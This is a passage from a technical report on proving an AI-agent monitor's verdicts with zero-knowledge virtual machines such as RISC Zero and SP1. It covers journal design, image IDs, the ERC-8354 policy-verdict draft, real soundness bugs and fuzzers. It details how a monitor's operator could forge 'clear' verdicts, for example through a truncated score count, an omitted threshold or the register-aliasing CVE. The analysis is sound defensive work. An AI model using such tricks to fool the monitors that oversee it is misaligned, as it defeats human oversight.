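The verifier also has to read the journal. A receipt for "violation" is as valid as one for "clear", so software that only checks whether verification succeeded would miss the verdict. If the guest program depends on a value it cannot check, Sigma Prime recommends putting that value in the journal for the verifier to check. In its example, a program reads account data from an Ethereum block. The program can confirm that the data belongs to the block, but not that the block is real, so the verifier checks the block's hash against the blockchain.

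Finally, the receipt must not be a fake one from RISC Zero's development mode. According to RISC Zero's *dev-mode* documentation, such a receipt has a normal journal but fails standard verification. It passes only if the verifier's software is also in development mode, which a single environment variable can switch on. Developers can prevent this by building the software with the `disable-dev-mode` option, which is off by default.

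### Three journals for the same rule

Suppose the honest scores are 2, 3 and 4, the customer has the right image ID, and the operator wants a "clear". How the operator can mislead the customer depends on what the guest program writes to the journal. In the table, the guest program computes c = H(r, s₁, s₂, s₃), a commitment to the scores, and the host supplies the threshold t.

| Journal | What a valid receipt proves |
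|---|---|
| "clear" | The prover knew three scores that total less than 8 |
| "clear", c | The prover knew three scores that match c and total less than 8 |
| "clear", c, t | The prover knew three scores that match c and total less than t |

A journal with only "clear" provides no evidence about the agent, because the customer could run the guest program herself, enter 1, 1 and 1, and produce an equally valid receipt without any contact with the agent.

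Adding c to the journal helps if the operator has already committed to the scores. Suppose the operator sent an auditor c, a commitment to the scores 2, 3 and 4, before anyone asked for a verdict. The operator then can't produce an input that gives both "clear" and the same c without finding a hash collision. The customer still has to compare the c in the journal with the auditor's copy, since `verify()` does not do this.

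If c first appears in the journal, the operator can commit to 1, 1 and 1 instead. The commitment still has some use, because a court could later order the operator to open it, and the operator could not then produce different scores. Opening it would not establish whether those scores describe what the agent did.

If the threshold is part of the program, the image ID already fixes it, so it does not need to be in the journal. But an operator with many customers might prefer one program that reads each customer's threshold from the host, such as 5 for a hospital and 10 for a game studio. Suppose a customer's contract sets the threshold at 8. If the journal omits the threshold, the operator can enter the honest scores, match the earlier c, set the threshold to 10 and get a valid "clear". The customer would know only that the total is below some threshold. If the journal included the threshold,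 she would see that the operator had used 10.

### What stays hidden, and what leaks

RISC Zero's *Security Model* sets the goal that a proof reveal nothing beyond the journal, the image ID and the exit code. But a verifier can often infer more than the journal explicitly contains. Of the 125 possible sets of three scores from 1 to 5, only 35 total less than 8, so "clear" rules out 90 of them. Several receipts for the same scores can reveal more. If one receipt gives "clear" with a threshold of 10 and another gives "violation" with a threshold of 9, the total must be 9.

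The form of the receipt also makes a difference. RISC Zero offers these:

| Receipt | Contents | Reveals how long the run was? |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | One STARK for each segment | Partly |
| Succinct | A single STARK for the whole run | No |
| Groth16 | A single Groth16 proof made from a succinct receipt | No |
| Fake | No proof | Not applicable |

The length of a run can be sensitive. A rule that checks a record action by action takes longer when the record contains more actions, so a composite receipt could reveal roughly how much the agent did. RISC Zero recommends succinct receipts when privacy is critical.

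RISC Zero has not yet published a mathematical proof that its receipts are zero-knowledge, and it advises users with critical privacy needs to wait for one or do their own analysis. *zkTLS*, a post on a developer forum, repeats a stronger claim that RISC Zero's added randomness only makes private data hard to recover, and that converting the receipt to Groth16 would make it properly zero-knowledge. This claim is second-hand and I would not rely on it much, but if it is right, privacy is a better reason for an operator to convert receipts than making them smaller.

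Some other zkVMs do not hide inputs. OtterSec notes that some of the systems it examined are verifiable-computing systems, which prove that a computation was correct but are not fully zero-knowledge. Succinct's *Enum SP1Proof* lists four proof formats for SP1 but does not specify which of them hide the private input. An operator who wants to keep scores secret needs to check that the chosen system and proof format hide inputs before publishing any proofs.

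Zero knowledge also does not hide anything from the machine that makes the proof. RISC Zero's *Options for Proof Generation* recommends that users with private inputs make proofs on their own hardware rather than through Boundless, an open market for proving. If the operator used Boundless, the scores would be hidden from the customer but visible to the third party making the proof.

### Why not just rerun the rule?

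An auditor who is allowed to see the three scores has no use for a receipt, because they can add the scores and compare the total with 8 themselves. This takes almost no time, and the answer does not depend on whether the zkVM has bugs.

RISC Zero's *zkVM Quick Start* notes that the resources needed for proving are proportional to the number of processor cycles and segments. A receipt is worth generating if the inputs must stay hidden or the computation is long. The three-score rule is a short computation, so only the need to hide its inputs would justify a receipt.

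Even then, the operator could use less computation by publishing a commitment with each verdict and letting an auditor open some of the commitments and rerun the rule. The customers would have to trust the auditor, though, and would have no check on the verdicts the auditor skipped.

### Cost and assurance in ZKMLOps

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira et al., 2025) compares the running times of proofs and weaker methods. It introduces ZKMLOps, a framework for organizing zero-knowledge audits of machine-learning systems. The experiments used ezkl and snarkjs, which turn a model into a fixed circuit, so the times do not apply directly to a zkVM.

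Their smallest model, which predicts income, has 110 parameters and took 4.7 microseconds to run on an Apple M4 Pro. Proving the run with ezkl took 594 milliseconds, more than 100,000 times as long. Checking the proof took 135 milliseconds, about 29,000 times as long as running the model. An auditor who could see the model and its input should just run the model.

The alternatives include trusted execution environments (TEEs) and multi-party computation. A TEE is isolated hardware that runs code and signs a statement of which code ran. In multi-party computation, several parties compute a result together without sharing their data. Scaramuzza and colleagues took the figures for both from earlier work on larger models.

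| Method | Cost | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Run without proof | 4.7 µs | The prover |
| Proof for 1 run in 1,000 | 1.49 ms per run on average | Cryptography and the sampling |
| Proof for 1 run in 10 | 58.79 ms per run on average | Cryptography and the sampling |
| Proof for every run | 594 ms | Cryptography |
| TEE | 1.05 to 2.13 times an ordinary run | The hardware and its microcode |
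| Multi-party computation | 30 s for one image model | That the parties do not collude |

They conclude that full proofs suit on-demand audits, where an auditor asks about a single decision and may need to recheck the evidence months later. For a constant stream of decisions, they prefer sampling, or a trusted execution environment if the auditor trusts the hardware.

Some of the measurements are questionable. The paper reports that proving one run in 1,000 takes four orders of magnitude less time than proving every run, but its figures give a factor of about 400. The test stream had only 300 inputs, so most repetitions would include no proof at all. For a model with about 7,800 parameters, the average time per run with sampling was 4.8 microseconds, less than the 6.7 microseconds for an ordinary run, presumably because the sampler never picked an input to prove.

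In a single run for each of five sizes of image model, proving took about 7.8 seconds every time, although the largest model does 30 times as much arithmetic as the smallest. Scaramuzza and colleagues explain that ezkl padded all five circuits to the same size.

An inquiry into one disputed verdict from a monitor fits the description of an audit on demand, while a monitor that judges thousands of actions an hour is closer to a stream.

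ZKMLOps also restricts which inputs the prover can choose. In the paper's example, a bank proves that its approved model produced a credit score. A regulator approves a set of test inputs in advance, and the bank must show that each input it uses belongs to the Merkle tree of those inputs. This works for a credit model because the regulator can decide what to test, but nobody can approve a monitor's records in advance because they don't exist until the agent acts.

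Scaramuzza and colleagues also describe a "deployment integrity gap", in which a company can keep producing proofs about the approved model while it runs a different one in production. They compare the general problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars behaved differently under test. A monitor's operator could likewise generate receipts with the approved rule while using a more lenient rule to decide when to stop the agent. To close the gap, they suggest having a TEE attest to the running service, signing a log of which models the service loads, or keeping a hash chain of every input and output.

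## The image ID as a commitment to code

A receipt proves that the program with a given image ID produced a given journal. The customer never sees that program run, so the ID is her only link between the receipt and the verdict rule in her contract. How much she can conclude from the ID depends on how RISC Zero computes it and who has examined the program it identifies.

### From compiled program to image ID

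A compiler turns the guest program's source code into a binary, a file of machine instructions and fixed data. The code that computes the image ID is in RISC Zero's *risc0-binfmt 3.0.4* (2025). It works in four steps:

1. It places the instructions and fixed data at their addresses in an otherwise empty memory of 2³² bytes. It also adds a kernel, the system software that runs underneath the guest program, and the addresses where the two start.
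2. It cuts the memory into about 4.2 million pages of 1 kB each and hashes every page. (Nearly all of them are empty, so it computes the hash of an empty page once and reuses it.)
3. It combines the page hashes in pairs, as in any Merkle tree, until 22 levels later one root remains.
4. It hashes the root once more, together with a fixed starting value for the program counter. The result is the 32-byte image ID.

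Suppose the operator changes the threshold from 8 to 10. A RISC-V compiler can turn "is the total less than 8?" into one 32-bit instruction, 00852513 in hexadecimal, which contains the number 8. With a threshold of 10, the instruction is 00a52513, which differs in a single bit. This changes the hash of the page containing the instruction, every hash above it in the tree, and the image ID, so a receipt from the new program fails verification against the old ID. To give the new program the old ID, the operator would have to find a hash collision.

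The same tree stops the host from swapping code during a run. According to RISC Zero's *Guest Optimization Guide*, the host supplies each page when the program first needs it, and the zkVM checks a Merkle proof that the page belongs to the committed memory. A page with the altered threshold would fail this check. The checks take about 1,130 processor cycles per page on average.

Debug information and timestamps do not affect the ID, because the zkVM never loads them into memory. Binaries must load exactly the same memory to have identical IDs, so RISC Zero's conclusion that "functionally equivalent" binaries have identical IDs is too broad. Two programmers who write the three-score rule differently will usually get different IDs, even if their programs give the same output for every input.

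The ID can also change even if the rule stays the same. Version 3.0.4 of RISC Zero's software computes the ID from the guest program and a kernel, but an older release used only the guest program, so the same rule has a different ID in each.

Succinct's SP1 uses a verification key for the same purpose. Sigma Prime explains that compiling an SP1 program produces a large proving key for the prover and a small verification key for the verifier, and that both work only for that program. Succinct Labs' *sp1-prover 4.1.2* can hash the verification key to 32 bytes, which a blockchain contract can store cheaply. Sigma Prime advises auditors to regenerate the key themselves and to treat a new key as a replacement of the whole program.

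### The binary, its source and its description

A customer who wants to rely on an image ID needs evidence for three separate claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What she still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| This binary ran | A receipt that verifies against the ID | The proof system |
| This source code produced the binary | Someone rebuilt it and got the same ID | The compiler |
| The source code does what its description promises | Reading, testing and auditing | The reviewers |

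The receipt supports only the claim about the binary. To connect the binary to its source, someone has to recompile the source, which works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that everyone who follows the same steps gets the same binary. Different compiler versions or settings can produce different instructions from the same source.

RISC Zero's build tool solves this by compiling inside a container, an isolated environment with fixed software versions, and printing the image ID. An auditor with the source can run the tool and compare the IDs. Succinct Labs' *Verify the OP Succinct binaries* describes the same check for a deployed system, in which users rebuild three SP1 programs in a container and compare the resulting keys with the ones in the blockchain contract. Axiom's *Reproducible Builds*, part of the documentation for the competing zkVM OpenVM, states that using OpenVM securely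 requires a deterministic build, because users otherwise cannot match a binary to the program they care about.

A matching ID does not prove that the compiler worked correctly, because two people who use the same faulty compiler get the same fault and the same ID. RISC Zero therefore lists the compiler among the components that users must trust, and it holds developers responsible for errors in the logic of their guest programs.

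### Unknown programs, secret rules and upgrades

A customer who gets the ID only from the operator cannot learn from it what the program does. But if the operator published the ID before the first verdict, customers can check that they all received the same one and that it has not changed. The operator then cannot switch to a more lenient program for one difficult case without their noticing.

An operator may have a good reason to keep the source secret, as a tax office does with its audit rule. An auditor can then read the source in confidence, rebuild the program and sign the image ID, much as the certification agency vouched for the supplier's emissions program. Proving the compilation inside a zkVM, as in the earlier experiment with 200 C programs, could replace the rebuild, but somebody would still have to read the source.

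Publishing the ID can also reveal the secret. If a customer knows everything about the three-score program except the threshold, she can compile it with each threshold from 4 to 15 and see which of the twelve IDs matches. (Any other threshold would give the same verdict whatever the scores.) This is the same problem as with the 125 possible sets of scores, and the operator can use a similar remedy by including a long random constant in the program's fixed data.

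Upgrades create a different problem, because every bug fix changes the ID. *Transparency Report 18*, by Toufeeq, describes an emergency upgrade of the Avail blockchain network. After a vulnerability was found in Plonky3, a library that SP1's software depends on, the network's technical committee approved a new version and a new SP1 verification key, with signatures from five of its seven members.

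The monitor's customer has no such committee. A new ID might mean a repaired bug, a newer kernel or a higher threshold, and she cannot tell which from the ID. The auditor has to compare the old and new source code and rebuild the program again. If the old program had a serious flaw, the customer must also stop accepting its ID, because the operator can keep running the old program and producing valid receipts.

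Finally, the operator might supply the threshold as private input, as in the example of the hospital and the game studio. The image ID then fixes only the instruction to compare the total with some number t, so something else has to fix t.

### ERC-8354: a fixed interpreter and a hidden policy

*ERC-8354* (Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, 2026), a draft standard for Ethereum, proposes a solution to this problem. It covers AI agents that carry out transactions on a blockchain. A company checks each proposed action against its rules, and a contract on the blockchain carries out the action only if it receives a valid proof that the rules allow it. The verdict therefore comes before the action, whereas a monitor reads the record afterwards.

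They compare the rules to a card network's fraud rules. The network applies them to every purchase, changes them often, and keeps them secret because fraudsters could use them to avoid detection. Putting such rules on a public blockchain would reveal them to fraudsters, and a plain signature on the word "allowed" would not show that the company had applied them.

The program that the company proves is an interpreter, a general program that reads rules as data and applies them. The rules themselves are private input. The Ethereum draft requires the interpreter to do the following in each run:

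- Hash the private rules and check that this hash is in a public registry.
- Hash the private details of the proposed action and check that the result matches a public hash of the action. The contract computes the same hash from the action it is about to carry out.
- Apply the rules and compute the decision, instead of accepting a decision as input.

(Further fields give each verdict an expiry time and limit it to one use.)

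Two public values separate the code from the rules:

| Value | What it commits to | When it should change |
|---|---|---|
| Program key | The interpreter | When the company repairs or replaces the interpreter |
| Policy root | The registry's contents, including the hash of the rules | When the company changes its rules |

If the rules were part of the program, every weekly change to them would produce a new verification key and require a new verifier on every blockchain that uses it. With an interpreter, the key stays the same and only the policy root changes. But an interpreter has to handle any set of rules, so each proof costs more than a proof for one specific rule. Fatonie and colleagues accept the higher cost because the company pays for proving, while changing keys would burden everyone who checks verdicts.

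The three-score monitor could copy this design. The operator would publish one image ID for all customers and a separate hash p = H(r, t) for each customer's threshold t, where r is a random value. The guest program would compute p from its private input and write it to the journal. The hospital could then check that the hash in the journal for a "clear" matches the one published for its own threshold of 5, without revealing that number to other customers. Both the image ID and p are necessary. In the forum thread on *ERC-8354*, one participant likewise treats the verification key and the policy commitment together as a commitment to the judging logic.

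The draft defines the policy commitment as a plain hash of the rules, so an auditor who receives the rules can check them against the registry. The stated reason for omitting a secret blinding value is that even someone with the rules could not verify a blinded hash. But rules that are easy to guess must still include a long random value, which the auditor also needs. For a policy as short as "threshold 8", this is practically the same as the commitment H(r, m) from the beginning of the report.

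The company must keep the old versions of its rules when it adds new ones, because an auditor who investigates an old decision needs the rules that applied then. The current policy root covers these old versions too. The interpreter only has to find the rules somewhere under that root, and the verdict's public fields don't include the version number, so a company could apparently apply last year's more lenient rules and still cite the current root. Making the version number public would let the contract check for this.

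The draft's public output distinguishes between a rule that forbids the action, the absence of any rule that allows it, and a failure to evaluate the rules. This distinction would be useful for monitors even without the rest of the draft, because a monitor that can return only "clear" or "violation" must return one of them even when it cannot read the record.

### Faithful to the wrong rule

According to the draft, a valid proof shows that the program ran correctly, but not that its rules are sound. A company whose rules allow everything can still produce valid proofs. In the three-score example, the operator could commit to a threshold of 100, which no total can reach, and the interpreter would correctly return "clear" every time. An auditor who saw the committed policy would immediately notice the unreachable threshold.

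A faulty interpreter is harder to notice. Suppose the committed threshold is 8, as the contract requires, but the interpreter adds only the first two scores. With scores of 2, 3 and 4, it gets 5 instead of 9 and returns "clear". The proof is valid, and an auditor who opens the policy finds the right threshold. The auditor would find the mistake only by examining the interpreter or testing it with known scores.

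A verdict proves what Fatonie and colleagues call "action-level integrity", meaning that the interpreter with this program key evaluated this action and allowed it. Their standard does not prove "interpreter-level fidelity", meaning that the interpreter implements the policy the company intends. An interpreter that consistently applies the wrong rule produces proofs that look exactly like those of a correct one.

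In July, Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, in *[Draft/Idea] Confidential Agent Policy Verdicts*, recommended dealing with this by publishing a machine-checkable proof that the interpreter is equivalent to a readable reference definition. Their later text instead suggests a public record of the interpreter's specification, code version, review method and origins. A post in the thread on *ERC-8354* concedes that such a record makes a claim permanent and attaches a name to it, but does not make it true. The record is much weaker evidence than an equivalence proof, but much easier to produce.

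Writing a second interpreter and comparing the results would catch some mistakes. However, a commenter in the thread on *ERC-8354* points out that errors in different code are not necessarily independent. Two teams can misread the same sentence in a specification in the same way.

Secret rules make errors harder for outsiders to find. An agent that receives a refusal cannot tell whether the company applied a harsh rule correctly or a fair rule incorrectly. The draft calls a company that will show its rules to nobody "an unaccountable oracle with extra steps", and it encourages companies to publish who can compel them to disclose their rules, on what grounds and how quickly.

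The program key is also a weak point, since the company can replace it. It may do so to fix the interpreter, or to change what every future verdict means without editing the published policy. The draft advises verifiers to watch for key changes and to treat an unannounced change like a revocation.

### Mistakes in the guest program

Most errors in guest programs will be accidental. The previous section showed how an operator could enter an impossible score and make a 32-bit total wrap around to 4. Sigma Prime recommends a compiler setting, `overflow-checks = true`, that stops the program when this happens. The setting does not catch errors in converting between number types, so a program that converts a 64-bit number to 32 bits still silently discards the upper half.

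Converting a number to a smaller size could defeat the monitor even if the program checks every score. Suppose the guest program first reads how many scores to expect, as a 64-bit number, and converts it to the 32-bit native size of RISC Zero's processor. If the operator enters 4,294,967,296, the converted number is 0, so the program reads no scores, gets a total of 0 and returns "clear". Testing the same code on a 64-bit laptop would not reveal this, because the number stays intact there. The guest program can prevent the attack by rejecting any count outside a reasonable range before converting it.

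A library written for ordinary computers may assume a 64-bit processor, or expect the operating system to provide random numbers or the time. Inside a zkVM, these assumptions can fail without an obvious error. Sigma Prime recommends using small libraries that an auditor can read in full, and testing the RISC-V version of the program. A library's code becomes part of the binary, so the image ID commits to the library version and any vulnerabilities in it, and removing a vulnerability changes the ID.

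### A valid proof of an impossible circuit

In 2026, a mistake of this kind let outsiders prove a false claim with a widely discussed program. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), by researchers from Google and other institutions, estimates what a quantum computer would need to break the cryptography behind Bitcoin and Ethereum signatures. The researchers used SP1 to prove that they had an improved quantum circuit without publishing it.

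The guest program is a simulator. It reads the secret circuit as private input and tests it on 9,024 random inputs, stopping with an error if the circuit gives a wrong answer. It also counts the circuit's operations, qubits (the units of quantum memory) and Toffoli gates (operations that are especially hard to carry out on quantum hardware). The public output contains upper limits for these counts.

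About two weeks later, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presented a proof with better numbers and the same verification key:

| Proof | Operations | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer gates | 17,000,000 | 1,425 | 2,100,000 |
| Google, fewer qubits | 17,000,000 | 1,175 | 2,700,000 |
| Trail of Bits | 8,300,000 | 1,164 | 0 |

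The security firm had not improved the quantum algorithm. It had found two mistakes in the simulator.

The first was that the simulator did not check that the operation numbers in the circuit file were between 0 and 17, the range it supports. Google's programmers had switched off this check, presumably to save processor cycles and so shorten proving time. The compiled program used one table to find the code that counts an operation and another to find the code that carries it out. A number past the end of the counting table led into the other table, so the simulator performed a Toffoli gate without counting it. The forged circuit contains 5,980,691 Toffoli gates, but the count given in the proof is zero.

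The other mistake was in the logic. A Toffoli gate takes two control qubits and flips a third if both are 1. The simulator did not require the three to be different. With the same qubit x in all three places, the gate computes

x XOR (x AND x) = 0

and erases the qubit. Real quantum gates must be reversible, and nobody can recover an erased value, so no quantum computer could run this circuit. The trick let Trail of Bits build ordinary, irreversible logic and avoid much of the extra work that a real quantum circuit needs.

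SP1 had correctly proven what the simulator did. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* also notes that the proof system worked but the program accepted invalid accounting. A verifier who had rebuilt the simulator and obtained the right key would still have accepted the forged proof. Reading the source might have revealed the missing checks, but Trail of Bits also had to examine the compiled binary to exploit the counting mistake, because the source does not show where the compiler puts its tables.

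Google used a 64-bit version of SP1, which ruled out another attack that Trail of Bits was pursuing. That attack might have worked on the 32-bit version.

Google has patched the simulator, and Trail of Bits considers the scientific claims unaffected. Trail of Bits says it could find the mistakes only because Google published the simulator and clear instructions. If a monitor's operator keeps the guest program secret, outsiders can't check it this way, but the operator, who chooses the private input, can still look for such mistakes and exploit them. The forged quantum proof still passes with Google's original verification code, so repairing the program protects only verifiers who no longer accept the old key.

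## How far the proof system itself can be trusted

In the forged quantum proof, SP1 worked correctly and the guest program was at fault. If the zkVM itself has a weakness, an operator can cheat even with a flawless program. The customer checks the receipt against the right image ID and verification succeeds, but the run described in the receipt never took place. The weakness could lie in the mathematics or in the code, and all the forgeries described below exploited weaknesses in the code.

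### What 96 bits of security means

RISC Zero's *Cryptographic Security Model* puts the security of its prover for RISC-V programs at 96 bits, so a forger should expect to need about 2⁹⁶ attempts. Starknet's *Explore the Full Security Analysis of STARK* reports the same level for Starknet's own STARKs, meaning that an attacker who takes t steps succeeds with probability at most t/2⁹⁶. After 2⁶⁰ steps (about a billion billion), that probability would still be less than 1 in 68 billion.

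RISC Zero estimates that a million high-end GPUs, each running at 25 billion hashes per second, would need about 100,000 years to compute 2⁹⁶ hashes. "Cryptographically infeasible" therefore means that an attack exists but would take too much computation to carry out. Each bit of security lost halves the work, so at 76 bits the same GPUs would finish in about five weeks.

The stated level depends on the document. RISC Zero's 2024 security calculator targeted 100 bits, and the documentation for version 1.0 gave 97. A copy of the documentation on another site claims 98 bits for the whole system, but lists 96 for the RISC-V prover on the same page. The lowest figure is the one to use, because a forger only has to break the weakest step:

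| Step | Bits | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Proving each segment | 96 | Random oracle model, Toy Problem conjecture |
| Merging the segments | 99 | Random oracle model, Toy Problem conjecture |
| Converting to Groth16 | 99+ | Elliptic-curve assumptions, an honest setup |

The conversion to Groth16 adds assumptions that a STARK does not need. A quantum computer could break the elliptic curves that Groth16 uses, while nobody knows of a quantum attack on the STARK steps. Groth16 also depends on a setup that uses secret data. The setup for SP1's proofs had 18 contributors, and according to Succinct, it is secure if at least one of them destroyed their secret data. SP1 users who want to keep inputs private have to convert their proofs to Groth16 or a similar format called PLONK, because SP1's individual STARK proofs are not zero-knowledge.

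In the random oracle model, cryptographers treat the hash function as an oracle that returns a fresh random output for each new input. A real hash function is a fixed public program, so the model is an approximation, and attackers can sometimes exploit the difference. Succinct mentions a recent attack on Fiat–Shamir and avoids the attack by keeping its circuits shallower than the circuit for its hash function.

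A protocol that is safe when a live verifier picks the random challenges can become unsafe when the prover computes them by hashing, even if the hash function is perfect. Starknet describes a deliberately broken verifier that accepts even an invalid proof if every challenge starts with a zero. With 96 challenges, a prover facing a live verifier would succeed once in 2⁹⁶ tries. A prover who hashes can change each message until its hash starts with a zero, which takes about two tries per challenge, or about 200 in total. Real STARK verifiers have no such rule, but the example shows why the analysis has to cover each round separately.

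### Proven and conjectured bounds

The earlier estimate for RISC Zero's 50 FRI queries, (1/4)⁵⁰ or 2⁻¹⁰⁰, corresponds to 100 bits of security. It assumes that each query catches a cheating prover three times out of four, which nobody has proven. Two different low-degree polynomials disagree on at least three quarters of the points, but a cheating prover can also commit to values that follow no single polynomial and partly agree with several.

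Succinct's newer system, SP1 Hypercube, relies only on proven theorems. They apply when the committed values are so close to a low-degree polynomial that no other such polynomial could be equally close. With RISC Zero's setting of four points per row, this covers disagreement on up to 3/8 of the points, half of the conjectured 3/4. A query is then only guaranteed to catch a cheating prover three times out of eight, and all 50 miss with probability

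(5/8)⁵⁰ ≈ 2⁻³⁴

or about 1 in 16 billion. An operator with a few GPUs could make that many attempts. This does not mean that anyone can forge a RISC Zero receipt so easily, because 34 bits is only what this theorem guarantees for the queries. The best attack known to RISC Zero would still take about 2⁹⁶ attempts. Other theorems give somewhat better guarantees, but none reaches three in four. To get 100 bits from the queries with this theorem, RISC Zero would need 148 of them, and its proofs would be longer.

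The theorem proves less security than the stated level, and the rest depends on the Toy Problem conjecture, which says that the best known attack on STARKs is the best possible one. Under related conjectures about "proximity gaps", random folding almost never brings bad values closer to a low-degree polynomial, even at distances the theorems do not cover.

Researchers have recently attacked the strongest of these conjectures. Plonky3's *Soundness and Security* now warns developers that they cannot in general calculate FRI's security by multiplying the number of queries by the bits per query. The 100 bits above came from that calculation, with 50 queries at 2 bits each. SP1 Turbo, Succinct's older system, still relies on a conjecture about proximity gaps. Succinct maintains that its settings conjecturally provide 100 bits despite the attacks. The same multiplication also gives 100 bits for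 SP1 Turbo, but the system has some margin because it adds a puzzle that makes each forgery attempt take about 65,000 times as much computation.

RISC Zero's security page does not mention the attacks. An auditor should therefore record the system's security level as "96 bits, conjectured" and recheck the figure when new research is published.

### Missing constraints in RISC Zero

A verifier checks only the constraints that the programmers put into the circuit. If they forgot one, a false table can satisfy all the others. The polynomials then divide without remainder, the FRI check passes, and the receipt looks the same as one for a correct execution.

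Veridise's *RISC Zero's zkVM security* describes a small example from an audit. The circuit handled a value as four bytes but did not check that the last one, which it calculated by dividing by 2, was in the range of a byte. In the modulo-17 field, half of 3 is 10, because 2 × 10 = 20, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 17. In RISC Zero's field, half of 3 is about a billion, far too large for a byte, and a dishonest prover could use such a value. The developers fixed this by declaring the last byte as a byte, like the other three.

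In May 2025, Christoph Hochrainer reported a more serious gap. His report, in HackenProof's *Proof Forgery* (2025), included a proof that passed verification despite falsely claiming that 7 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 0. The remainder instruction reads two registers and writes the result to a third. A missing constraint let the prover make the circuit use the second input in place of the first, so it calculated the remainder of 5 divided by 5. According to RISC Zero's advisory, copied in Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-52484 risc0-zkvm* (2025), the flaw affected every three-register instruction in versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2.

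Addition is usually such an instruction. Suppose the compiled verdict rule adds each score to the running total, with the score as the first input and the total as the second. An operator who exploits the bug can replace the score with the total. Since the total starts at 0, every addition becomes 0 + 0, and the rule returns "clear" even though the operator entered the honest scores 2, 3 and 4 and the threshold and image ID are correct. HackenProof's *Circuit Breaker* notes that developers who used RISC Zero had no way to protect their own applications.

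RISC Zero rated the bug critical and added the constraint in version 2.1.0. Hochrainer received $50,000. The company also disabled the affected verifiers on blockchains, so they stopped accepting all version 2.0 receipts, genuine or forged. The advisory gives no instructions for receipts already saved. A customer cannot tell genuine receipts from forged ones, so she should distrust them all until the operator proves the runs again with a repaired version.

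Public databases can understate the severity of such a bug. *CVE-2025-52484* (2025), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists its severity as low, so an auditor who reads only high-severity advisories would have missed it.

The recommended upgrade was also missing a constraint. OSV's *CVE-2025-54873* describes a fault in versions 2.0.0 to 2.1.0 that let a prover choose between several results for some signed divisions and left the result of dividing by zero not properly constrained. RISC Zero fixed the fault in version 2.2.0.

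### SP1's register 0

RISC-V processors have a register, x0, that always contains 0. LambdaClass' *The future of ZK is in RISC-V zkVMs* describes how three firms, 3MI Labs, Aligned and LambdaClass, changed it in SP1. Their guest program writes one byte to memory and then runs a correct test for prime numbers. The host supplies both the byte and the address. When it supplied the value 1 and address 0, the write changed x0, the program reported that 42 is prime, and SP1's verifier accepted the proof.

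Succinct replied that SP1 already assumes programs are well-formed and not malicious, and said it would clarify its documentation. LambdaClass does not report any fix to the code or recall of old proofs. It objects that someone could hide such a write in one of a large program's many dependencies.

SP1's x0 flaw is easier to guard against than RISC Zero's missing constraint, which a prover could exploit without any suspicious code in the guest program. To exploit the x0 flaw, an attacker needs a guest program that writes to an address the host chooses. If an auditor has ruled out such writes in the verdict rule and its libraries, the flaw gives customers no reason to distrust the auditor's old SP1 receipts.

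Ruling them out can be difficult, as a later RISC Zero fault showed. GCVE's *GHSA-JQQ4-C7WQ-36H7* (2025) reports that when a guest program asked for input through the function `sys_read`, a dishonest host could write anywhere in the program's memory and run its own code there. Every guest program built with the affected versions was vulnerable, however carefully its developers had written it. The faulty code was part of the guest program, so the operator has to rebuild it with the fix, and customers have to switch to the new image ID.

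### Mistakes in verifiers

A circuit can have all its constraints and still be unsafe if the verifier leaves out a check. zkSecurity, a security firm, found that the verifier of the zkVM Jolt checked each step of a run but not whether the run had finished. A prover could stop the run before the program had written its result and still produce a proof that the verifier accepted. A monitor's operator could use such a flaw to end the run before the verdict rule reports a violation.

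Other mistakes affect Fiat–Shamir. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Sp1-Recursion-Circuit package*, versions of SP1 before 3.0.0 left one value out of the hash that determines a challenge. A prover who can change a value after learning the challenge has the same advantage as the operator in the modulo-17 example who knew in advance that z would be 3.

Newer systems have similar problems. Veridise (2026) audited the zkVM Airbender and found arithmetic constraints that the circuit never enforced, and a wrong variable that broke the link between an instruction and its second input register. It also found that the verifier did not properly tie some random challenges to the rest of the proof.

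Succinct advises critical applications to accept proofs only from approved provers, who also check that the claimed output is correct. A monitor's operator could hardly be its own approved prover, so someone else would have to fill that role and would see the monitor's scores.

### Searching for bugs by fuzzing

Fuzzing means running software on many generated inputs to find failures. It works well for completeness bugs, which prevent an honest operator from proving a true statement, because these bugs make the zkVM crash or give a wrong result. Soundness bugs, which let a dishonest operator prove a false statement, are harder to find because nothing goes wrong in an honest run, so the tester has to alter the execution trace as a dishonest operator would.

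Wen and colleagues built a fuzzer called BEAK that does both. They started with 60 rules that any zkVM for 32-bit RISC-V must enforce, such as keeping x0 at 0. BEAK generates programs that test these rules in unusual cases, such as division by zero, and compares the final registers with those of a reference emulator. It also changes values in the trace near the step where a rule applies. If the nearby constraints still hold, BEAK makes a complete proof from the altered trace and gives that proof to the zkVM's ordinary verifier. BEAK reports a soundness bug only if the verifier accepts the proof.

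In a test on 37 known bugs in six zkVMs, BEAK found 25, while Arguzz, an earlier fuzzer, found 5 in the same time. BEAK found all 21 of the known bugs in Jolt, Nexus and OpenVM, but only 1 of 5 in RISC Zero and 2 of 9 in SP1. If it finds nothing wrong with RISC Zero or SP1, that is therefore weak evidence that they are sound. Most of the bugs it missed involve parts specific to one zkVM, and the rest require changing several values in the trace together.

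BEAK also found 14 new bugs: 6 in Pico, 5 in OpenVM, 2 in Nexus and 1 in RISC Zero. The developers have fixed all of them. Three of the bugs, in Pico, OpenVM and RISC Zero, broke the rule that x0 stays 0. An operator could try to reduce the risk by proving each verdict in two different zkVMs, but unrelated teams evidently make some of the same mistakes.

*Introducing zkvmBlast* (Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore, 2026) describes a simpler approach, a tool that runs the same program on several zkVMs and a reference simulator and looks for disagreements. It found that SP1 6.0.2 and Pico 1.3.0 could run but not prove programs that send a result, such as the sum of 7 and 3, to register x0, which should discard it. It also found four executor bugs, in which a zkVM ran a program incorrectly before any proving began. In all four cases, the prover or the verifier stopped the faulty run.

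| Kind of bug | BEAK | zkvmBlast |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 16 of 28 known bugs | No new bugs, 1 known bug reproduced |
| Completeness | 9 of 9 known bugs | 3 new bugs |
| Executor | Counted under completeness | 4 new bugs |
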